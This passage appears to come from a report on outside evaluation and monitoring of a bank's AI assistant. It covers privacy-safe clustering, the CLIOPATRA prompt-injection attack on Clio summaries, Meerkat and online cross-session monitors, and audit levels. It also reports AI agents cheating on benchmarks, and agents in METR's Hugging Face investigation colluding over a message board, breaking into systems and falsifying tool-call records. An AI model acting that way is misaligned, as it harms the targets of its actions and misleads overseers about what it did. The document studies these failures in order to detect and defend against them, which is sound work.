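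The bank could divide the 5% by the number of tests, as with the daily probes, but the limit for each cluster would then be 1 in 100,000, and the bank would miss many real problems. An average cluster has 200 sessions and should contain 0.2 complaints at the normal rate. It would need five complaints to be flagged.

False-discovery control is more lenient. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the list, here to 10%. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, has three steps:

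1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 10% ÷ 5,000, the second smallest with 2 × 10% ÷ 5,000, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and keep that cluster and all those before it.

Suppose the last cluster to pass is number 60, whose limit is 60 × 10% ÷ 5,000 = 0.0012. If no cluster had a real problem, about 5,000 × 0.0012 = 6 of them would have p-values that small by chance. The bank has found 60, so it should expect about six of them, or a tenth, to be false alarms. With this limit, an average cluster needs only three complaints to pass.

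The bank should then assign next month's sessions to the existing clusters and test only the 60 suspects again. If six were false alarms, each has about a 5% chance of being flagged again, so probably none will be. The true problems will usually show lower ratios the second time, because a cluster is more likely to reach the list in a month when its count is high by chance.

This works only if the clusters keep the same definitions. If the bank ran k-means again on the new month, it would get different boundaries and couldn't repeat the test. In Taxi, new runs join existing clusters under unchanged rules, and anyone who edits the clusters has to publish a new version.

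Fresh sessions don't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If the judge misreads sessions about gambling refunds in May, it will misread them in June too, so a person still has to read examples before the bank changes anything.

### Minimum group sizes

Cluster descriptions can reveal personal details about the people whose sessions they summarize. "A widow in a small village disputes her late husband's gambling debts" would identify one customer to her neighbours. The simplest protection is a minimum group size, because a description of 50 people's sessions should contain only what they have in common.

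It also hides rare failures. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice to customers whose joint account holder has died, and 12 of them ask for help each month. If the service displays only clusters with at least 50 sessions, it won't show a cluster of these 12. K-means may also merge the 12 sessions into a large cluster about joint accounts, where they would be too few to affect its description.

Anthropic deals with this conflict by running Clio in two ways. For research on how people use Claude, it applies the minimum sizes and the privacy check. For safety investigations, it switches both off and lets a few authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts.

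In an audit of the research version, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 conversations for private information. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the model found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. The model had been 98% accurate on a separate test set. The audit measured accidental leaks and did not test deliberate attempts to cause them.

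### Recovering a patient's illness from a summary

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack by someone who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the illness she described to a chatbot. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies of a chat that mentions the same details, so that they are likely to land in the same cluster as hers. That cluster reaches 50 chats, and so appears, only if hers is included. The minimum size is meant to protect her, but here it lets the attacker confirm that her chat is in the cluster. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name the illness.

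They tried this on their own copy of Clio, with 100 invented medical chats hidden one at a time among 1,000 real conversations on other subjects. The attacker guessed only when a summary seemed to reveal the illness. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker made a guess for 17% of the targets, and every guess was right. When it ran on Qwen, a family of open models, the attacker made a guess for 65%, and 98% of the guesses were right. In a further test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness.

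The attack gets harder as the collection grows, because the planted chats are less likely to share a cluster with the target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic usually analyses far more than that. Annamalai and colleagues report that outside testers hired by Anthropic in 2026 could not identify any user, but say the testers didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, works at Google and helped design Urania, a rival to Clio, but the experiment is convincing evidence that several imperfect filters in a row can all fail together.

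The bank is less exposed if only a few employees see its cluster descriptions. It should still treat every customer message as a possible attempt to instruct the summarising model.

### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a report can reveal about any one record. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness and turns a collection of sessions into a report. Let x and x′ be two collections that are identical except that one contains an extra session. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible reports:

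Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under this definition, adding or removing one session can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a reader of the report learns little about whether a particular session was included. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the protection is very weak. The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to every count, with more noise for a smaller ε.

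*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio, built at Google, that meets this definition. The software adds noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it counts the sessions in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on that model leaving out private details.

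Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on the same public chats and measured what share of the topics in Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's:

| Privacy | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no noise | no noise | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. The researchers couldn't tell which topics disappeared first, but noise affects small counts most, so rare topics are the most likely to disappear. Even the "high" setting is fairly weak by the standards of the definition, since its parts add up to an ε of about 5, or a factor of nearly 150.

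A language model that compared the two sets of descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used Urania to analyze requests for generated images, cites this as evidence of Urania's quality. The evidence is weak, because when the same kind of evaluator scored the descriptions separately, both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the question under "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". At the bank, a description as general as Urania's would not lead anyone to the abolished travel form.

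The noise does weaken the attack on medical chats. When Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on Urania with ε = 25, the share of correct guesses with Claude models fell from 100% to 48%, because the noisy descriptions sometimes named an illness that nobody in the cluster had. But the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a customer who has 40 sessions about the same illness gets much less protection than the formula gives for a single conversation.

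Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tried to recover some of the lost detail. In their system, a category survives only if its noisy count exceeds:

1 + σ × z

Here σ is the amount of noise, and z depends on δ and is about 4.75 when δ is one in a million. With σ = 10, the limit is about 49 sessions. If the bank divides the same privacy budget among four questions instead of one, σ doubles and the limit rises to about 96. After the small categories are removed, a language model uses its general knowledge to suggest what might be missing, and the software sorts the sessions again with those suggestions included. On WildChat, answers to factual questions were correct 12.7 percentage points more often with the resulting data than with the best earlier method. The suggestions should help with rare subjects that a model can suggest, such as a death in the family, but much less with a fault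 that nobody expects.

### Keeping rare patterns visible

The bank has three ways to see small groups without exposing the people in them, and each has a cost.

Collecting sessions for longer can bring a small group up to the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the 12 sessions a month about a dead account holder reach it in the fifth month. But customers get bad advice in the meantime, the bank has to keep their conversations longer, and a cluster that spans five months may include sessions from several versions of the assistant.

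The bank can run the analysis on its own premises with software from the evaluation firm. Bank employees look at clusters of any size, while the firm receives only large clusters or noisy totals. Customers' words never leave the bank. However, the firm has to trust the bank to investigate the small clusters and report what it finds, which is awkward if the findings are embarrassing. Special hardware can reduce the need for trust. Chen and colleagues mention a Google system in which a language model summarises conversations inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read.

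Or it can give a few named outsiders access to small groups of sessions, forbid them by contract to identify customers, and record everything they open. Anthropic's safety investigations work similarly, but with its own staff. This option keeps the most detail and is the only one of the three that lets an outsider read the sessions behind a suspicious cluster, but it relies entirely on people following the rules.

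For most purposes, the bank could combine the last two. Its own staff would search clusters of every size, and the outside reviewers would read a random sample of the small ones to check that staff had not ignored anything serious.

### What grouping misses

Clustering sessions by topic doesn't help find a failure unrelated to topic. Suppose the assistant invents a fee in 1 session in 1,000, whatever the customer asks about. Every cluster then has about the same failure rate and a ratio close to 1, so none stands out. The bank could instead group sessions by what the assistant claimed or which tools it used, but somebody would have to guess which attribute matters, which brings back part of the original problem.

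A facet can also leave out the important detail. The summary "the customer asked the assistant to block a lost card, and it confirmed the block" is the same whether or not the block worked, so failed blocks would be grouped with thousands of successful ones. A second facet for tool errors would separate them, but the bank has to add it before processing the month's sessions or pay to process them again.

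Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't suited to a single example of extreme misuse, because one session doesn't form a group. It also doesn't reliably group sessions that are harmful only in combination. In the ransomware example, the script that encrypts files would join a cluster about backup tools, and the page that demands payment would join a cluster about web design. Both clusters would look normal, and the two requests would be as far apart as any others in the collection.

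## Finding violations whose evidence is spread over several sessions

To connect the script that encrypts files with the page that demands payment, a service has to look for sessions that fit together, even if they don't resemble each other. It starts with a collection of traces and a rule in plain language, which for the bank might be "nobody uses the assistant to prepare to empty someone else's account". It then has to find a small set of traces that together break the rule, or conclude that none exists.

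### Why simple methods fail

The simplest method is to have a per-session monitor score every trace and to treat the highest score as the score of the whole collection. This works if one trace contains the whole violation. If someone has divided a task into six ordinary-looking requests, all six get low scores, and the highest score comes from an unrelated session. Suppose the monitor mistakenly gives 1% of innocent sessions a score above 0.8. The chance that a collection of 600 innocent sessions contains at least one of these is:

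1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Nearly every collection of that size would therefore look suspicious, whether or not it contained an attack.

The service could instead show a judge model every possible set of traces. For sets of six among 600, the number of sets is:

(600 × 599 × 598 × 597 × 596 × 595) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 63 trillion

A judge that read 1,000 sets a second would need about 2,000 years. The size of the set, six, is also unknown in advance, so the service would have to try other sizes.

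### How Meerkat searches

Stein and colleagues built a system called Meerkat that examines only a tiny fraction of these sets. It works in five steps:

1. **Embed.** A model converts each trace into an embedding.
2. **Cluster.** The software arranges the traces in a hierarchy, with small groups of similar traces inside larger ones.
3. **Prepare the files.** It puts the traces and the hierarchy in a folder, along with the rule. It can add each trace's score from a per-session monitor.
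4. **Search.** An agent, here a language model that can open files and run commands, surveys the groups, reads traces from the suspicious ones and compares them with one another.
5. **Report.** The agent gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive and cites the passages that support it. It also scores each trace for how likely it is to belong to a set that breaks the rule.

The agent is instructed to use the groups for navigation, not as proof, and to recheck any suspected violation before reporting it. It can raise the score of a trace that the per-session monitor rated harmless.

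The two ransomware requests don't have to be in the same group, because the agent can move between groups. In Stein and colleagues' example, the script saves its key to rec_key.txt, and the same file name appears on the page that demands payment. An agent that reads both traces can notice the shared name, which a one-sentence summary of each request would probably leave out.

### Results on divided tasks

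Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections that each contained one harmful cybersecurity or biology task, which a language model had divided into six requests. They mixed these six requests with 20 or 100 times as many harmless ones, also written by a model.

They measured average precision, which shows how near the top of the list the six requests appear when the service sorts all traces by score. For each of the six, they calculated the share of traces down to that point that belonged to the attack, and they averaged the six shares. The result is 1 if all six requests come first, and about 0.01 if the 600 traces are in random order.

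| Collection | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Per-session monitor | Bayesian monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| Cybersecurity, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 | 0.332 |
| Cybersecurity, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Cybersecurity, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | not given | 0.053 |
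| Biology, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.176 |
| Biology, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | not given | 0.246 |
| Biology, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Biology, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | not given | 0.020 |

In the large biology collections, Meerkat scored 0.142 with Qwen3.5, while the per-session monitor did no better than a random order. A ranking in which every seventh trace belonged to the attack would score about 0.14, and a reviewer would find all six attack traces after reading 42 of the 600. But with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, Meerkat also scored close to random on the same collections.

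In Stein and colleagues' table, an agent without clusters did much better than Meerkat in two of the four cybersecurity rows and almost as well in the large biology collections with Qwen3.5. This contradicts their claim that Meerkat beats that agent in every setting. The results are good evidence that an agent should compare sessions, but much weaker evidence that it needs a hierarchy to do so.

The Bayesian monitor in the last column uses clusters without an agent. It starts from the per-session scores and estimates how likely each trace is to be harmful. It then scores each cluster, giving higher scores to large, closely related clusters where suspicious traces are concentrated. If a trace has probability p and its cluster has score c, its final score is:

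1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c)

A trace with p = 0.2 in a cluster with c = 0.5 gets a final score of 0.6. In a separate test on 50 large cybersecurity collections, the full method raised average precision from 0.036 for the raw per-session scores to 0.130. Without the cluster step, average precision was 0.020. The method is much cheaper than having an agent go through the files, and with GPT-5.4-mini it beat Meerkat on biology.

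More reasoning also helped when Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on a hard cybersecurity collection, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. The share of successful runs rose from 10% at the lowest level to 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. The test covered only one collection, and a run only had to rank the attack's traces better than chance to count as successful. Successful runs typically ranked an attack trace above at least 65% of the harmless ones, which could still leave about 200 harmless traces ahead of it.

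Meerkat is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. In Stein and colleagues' test on ten collections, its average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01 against such an attacker.

### Where searching across sessions adds little

Meerkat helps much less when a single trace contains all the evidence. TRACE is a set of coding sessions in which some agents cheat to pass their tests. In collections of 100 traces, Meerkat scored 0.481 with Qwen3.5 and the per-session monitor scored 0.521. On CUA-SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a second goal while doing office tasks, Meerkat scored 0.86 and the monitor 0.84.

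The gain was larger on ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. In collections of 100 traces, Meerkat scored 0.887 with Qwen3.5, while the monitor scored 0.793. But the monitor was better at deciding whether a collection contained any cheating. It got a perfect score, and Meerkat got 0.962. A bank that wants to catch false claims about blocked cards should therefore stay with its per-session monitor.

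### The answers in a leaderboard entry

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on real records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of how well agents complete tasks on a computer's command line. The top entry at the end of March 2026, from ForgeCode, had passed 81.8% of its runs. Meerkat, using Claude Opus 4.6, searched the 364 successful runs and found that the agent had received the answers to two tasks in a guidance file called AGENTS.md.

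In one task, the agent researched the question, opened the file, copied the answer from it and then checked the answer against the same file. A careful reader could catch this from one trace. In the other task, the agent had to work out a network of causes from data. The traces didn't show the file's contents, but in all five successful runs the agent skipped the analysis and wrote down the exact network that the test required, which is much stronger evidence of a violation than one such run would be.

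Stein and colleagues confirmed that nine runs had been given answers. Counting only those as failures would lower the entry's score to about 79.8%. But 110 of the successful runs mentioned the file or "project guidelines". When the researchers replaced the results of all runs that referred to the file with the same model's results from another entry, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have moved the entry from first place to fourteenth. That figure is probably too low, because in many of these runs the file seems to have contained only ordinary advice, such as how to install software.

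Stein and colleagues blame the developer for the supplied answers. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, however, write in their *leaderboard integrity update* that the agent itself creates the file at the start of a run, and that in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it there. They rescored those trials. In both accounts the agent had the answers, but the traces don't show whether anyone intended that.

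The choice of model mattered here too. GPT-5.4-mini found neither of the two tasks, GPT-5.4 found one, and only Opus 4.6 found both, with one false alarm. Even Opus 4.6 worked best after a filter had picked out the most suspicious traces.

Meerkat also found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of security puzzles, mostly by agents that had looked up published solutions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had earlier reported four cases, but from a different set of runs, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

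### Detecting divided tasks while they happen

Meerkat searches stored traces, so it may find a violation only after the harm is done. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, whose attackers had divided the work into small tasks for Claude Code. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

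Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while requests arrive. Davis Brown, the lead author, also worked on Meerkat. For each new request, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. **Score.** A per-session monitor rates the request and the conversation so far from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts them into an embedding.
3. **Assign.** The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and adds the request to the nearest one. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
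4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries from all accounts, without duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** The software calls a second model if the request itself scores highly, or if enough entries in the cluster have moderate scores and the sum of the highest ones passes a threshold.
6. **Decide.** The second model reads the request together with the most suspicious related entries, then allows or refuses it.

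Suppose the monitor acts on a single request only if it scores at least 0.8, and on a cluster if its five highest scores add up to at least 1.8. If five requests from different accounts score 0.4 each, the monitor wouldn't act on any of them individually. But if they are in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.0, so the second model reads them together.

The clusters also keep the monitor fast. If the bank had 1,000,000 earlier sessions in 5,000 clusters, the software would compare a new request with 5,000 cluster centres instead of every session. Only the rare requests that go to the second model have to wait for it. Brown and colleagues found that the delay for about 99% of traffic was close to that of an ordinary per-session monitor.

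The monitor was tested on 50 simulated attacks on security exercises, each hidden among public records of coding agents and web chats. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Online monitor | Per-session monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Caught 81.1% to 87.2%, refused 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations | Caught 75.0%, refused 2.72% |
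| 100, stricter limit on false alarms | Caught 65.8%, refused 1.47% | Caught 55%, refused 1.47% |
| 100, looser limit on false alarms | Caught 85.0%, refused 4.30% | Caught 85.0%, refused 9.01% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4 on the researchers' main measure. They counted a missed attack as detected at its end, so part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

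Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a per-session monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its rows have different false alarm rates, but the monitor plainly performed worse when there was more harmless traffic.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attempts led to several improvements and showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. People often reuse similar jailbreak wording in new sessions, so their attempts fall into the same clusters. Brown and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could still complete part of a task.

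### Reading the whole log at once

Models can now read very long inputs, so a service could give one model all the sessions in order. Azarafrooz (2026), of the company Intrinsec AI, tests this approach in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench.

The benchmark has two sets of 54 invented scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks spread over several sessions, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless scenarios that look like attacks. In one of these look-alikes, a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval. In the harder set, fewer sessions look suspicious on their own.

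Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One read each session separately, and another read the whole log. The third read only a memory of up to 50 messages, which the software selected because they differed most from those it had already processed.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, basic set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
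| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The model that read the whole log caught fewer attacks than the one that read each session separately, even though the whole log should contain all the evidence. Length alone can't explain this, because even the longest log filled only 14.8% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the result to the many ordinary messages, which obscured the few important ones. In the harder set, the model with the whole log caught five attacks that the session-by-session reader missed, but it missed six that the other caught. Five attacks escaped all three detectors.

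The memory of 50 messages did best overall, although part of its lead may come from its instructions, which Azarafrooz adapted to the shorter input. The samples are also small, so in the harder set, 19 of 26 is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 86%, and 13 of 26 with one between about 32% and 68%. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as directional, and notes that the prompts were first drafts and all the models came from Anthropic. The results give good reason to doubt that a longer input will solve the problem, but they don't show how large a memory the bank would need.

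### What it costs innocent users

As with rare failures, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If the online monitor refused 1.47% of the bank's harmless sessions, it would refuse 14,700 of them a month. Suppose 20 groups of fraudsters use the assistant in that month and the monitor catches 13 of them. The bank would refuse more than 1,100 harmless sessions for every group it caught. If staff reviewed the flagged sessions instead, they would need about 735 hours to read them.

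These mistakes are also harder to correct than those of a per-session monitor. A customer may get a refusal partly because of what strangers wrote in other sessions, and the bank can't show her that evidence without exposing them. Three logins on one device could belong to a gang or to a family sharing a tablet. Brown and colleagues tell their second model to give a lot of weight to similar evidence from separate sessions. When a new software flaw becomes public, security staff at many companies may ask about it on the same day, and their harmless questions would then look like corroborating evidence. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

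Linking sessions reduces privacy even when every suspicion is correct. Stein and colleagues warn that someone could use a collection of traces to work out which requests came from the same person, which could enable surveillance. For example, a customer might keep a separate login for questions about a divorce, and a search that connects it to her other login removes that separation, whether or not she has done anything wrong. The coded identifiers described earlier limit the harm, as long as the bank looks up the customers behind them only after a person has confirmed the finding.

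Nobody has measured these costs on a provider's live traffic. All three studies simulated the divided attacks. In Meerkat's tests on divided tasks, a language model generated the harmless requests. In the online monitor's tests, they came mostly from software and web tasks, with no large population of honest security workers. Attacks are probably also much rarer in real traffic. Six requests among the bank's million monthly sessions would be about 1 in 167,000, compared with 1 in 100 in the hardest tests of Meerkat and the online monitor.

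### Who can run these searches

An outside service can run Meerkat if the bank gives it the full text of its traces. The largest collections in the tests held only 600 traces, so the service can't simply run it on a million sessions at once. If the service divided them at random into batches of 600, two related sessions would land in the same batch only about once in 1,670 cases. It would first have to find groups of sessions using evidence that is easier to check, such as a shared device code or a suspicious cluster, and then have the agent search each group. The Bayesian monitor could supply some of these groups, and the bank could compute the monitor's scores and embeddings without the text leaving its own servers.

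Only a system in the path of live requests can refuse them, so the bank or the provider has to run the full online monitor. An outside service could follow the same steps on traces as they arrive and alert the bank a few minutes later. This would often be soon enough to stop a transfer that takes a day, but not one that takes seconds.

A service that works for one deployer cannot detect a task that someone has divided among several companies' products. A person might ask a bank's assistant one question, ask a shop's assistant another, and use a developer account for the rest. If all three run on models from the same provider, that provider may be the only party with every part of the task. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Code because the sessions ran on its own service.

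The provider sees requests from more companies than the bank does, but often in less detail. All the bank's customers may reach the provider through a single business account, so the provider can't tell whether two requests came from one person unless the bank passes on a code for each customer. It also doesn't know which logins share a device or whether any money moved. The bank and its outside service therefore have better evidence of fraud against the bank's own customers, but they depend on the provider to search for tasks spread over many companies and to warn them. If someone divides a task among several providers, each provider sees only its own part, and they can find the whole task only by sharing what they know.

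## Independence, access and legal duties

An external evaluation service can have its own servers and credentials and still belong to the bank whose assistant it evaluates. Suppose the head of the service discovers that the assistant has been giving older customers more cautious loan advice for a year. If she reports to the executive who launched the assistant, he can decide whether anyone else hears about it. If another organisation runs the service, she doesn't work for him and he may not be able to stop her from publishing, but she will probably see fewer of the bank's records.

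### What an outside organisation adds

The usual argument for outside evaluation is that developers have a conflict of interest. Williams and Scurrell argue that a company that wants to release a product will design tests to confirm that it is ready, when the tests should look for as many failures as possible. They expect slow harms, such as dependence, to get the least attention because they appear late and are hard to trace to one product. Internal testers are also mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. Aviation, medicine and financial accounting all have outside checks for similar reasons. The argument is plausible but rests on incentives and precedents. Williams and Scurrell leave it to future research to measure how many more failures a company finds with outside help.

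Even an honest internal finding may not convince outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't fully solve this problem for the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It recommends that independent auditors examine these details and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for inviting evaluators in. The bank can't publish its customers' conversations, but it could let a reputable firm read some of them and have the firm report its findings.

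An outsider can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. None of the four would probably open its unreleased models to a rival. Similarly, if a firm served twenty banks and wrong answers rose at all of them on the same day, it could suspect the model they share. A bank that saw only its own results might spend a week checking its own instructions.

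### What it costs

Companies worry most about confidentiality. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Such control could also keep reviewers from publishing evidence about risk, since that evidence can itself be a trade secret.

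This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. Outsiders can't judge whether he is right without seeing the details.

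The other difficulty is money. As Williams and Scurrell point out, an evaluator that depends on a company's fees has much the same conflict of interest as the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

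An independent test can still be inaccurate. If a bank's application fails to block a card, an outside firm's judge model can miss the failure, just as the bank's own can. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

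### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading AI developer. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Continuous monitoring | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its interface, and some internal information | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
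| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Limited | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extensive and automated | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Everything relevant to risk | Several million dollars a year |

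At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and could catch a company that reports only its favourable results. They could rule out deliberate, well-funded deception only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers now and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

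Continuous evaluation therefore starts small at AAL-2, where auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers get. It becomes central at AAL-3, with automated detection of changes in behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want it because an audit can go out of date within days. They propose that every audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor approves the bank's assistant under version 41 of its instructions, the approval would lapse when the service detects version 42.

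The levels combine depth of access with length of the work, and the two don't always go together. A firm that sends the bank's assistant hourly probes for five years works continuously but has less access than an AAL-1 auditor. It could tell the bank when an old conclusion no longer holds, but couldn't provide the confidence of AAL-3. The typical access described for each level is also mainly to models, training records and staff, with no mention of customers' sessions. An auditor could therefore reach a high level without seeing the sessions needed to find a group difference or growing dependence.

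Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing. The levels are a proposed vocabulary, and nobody has tested whether auditors at a higher level find more failures.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports what they found. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI in three visits:

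| Visit | Purpose | Transcripts available |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | To answer seven agreed questions about the agents | About 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in |
| 5 and 6 August | To clarify how OpenAI had built the data set and run more experiments | The same 285 or so |
| 15 and 16 August | To fill gaps that METR had reported | A further, overlapping set of 1,196, from agents that had used a shared message board |

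The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' written reasoning. METR also received a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The third visit was important because METR needed records of agents that hadn't joined in to work out what share of the agents on the board had. Transcripts selected for signs of a break-in can show only how some agents behaved.

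METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked more than to steal the answers. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A perfect reader of one transcript could have seen that the agent was breaking the rules, but not how many other agents were involved or how they divided the work. METR worked this out by matching messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments from a single coordinating agent, directly or through other agents.

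METR also tested whether its records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the records covered only a little over 90% of that activity because parts of many transcripts were missing. An outside firm could use a random sample in the same way when comparing the bank's gateway copies with its exported logs.

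### What METR could not check

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, and whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the wider investigation METR had called for, which would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months.

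Within the agreed subjects, METR still depended on OpenAI's records. It couldn't question the internal research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But the agents had experimented with falsifying their records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool calls, although all those METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on servers that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board but can't rule it out.

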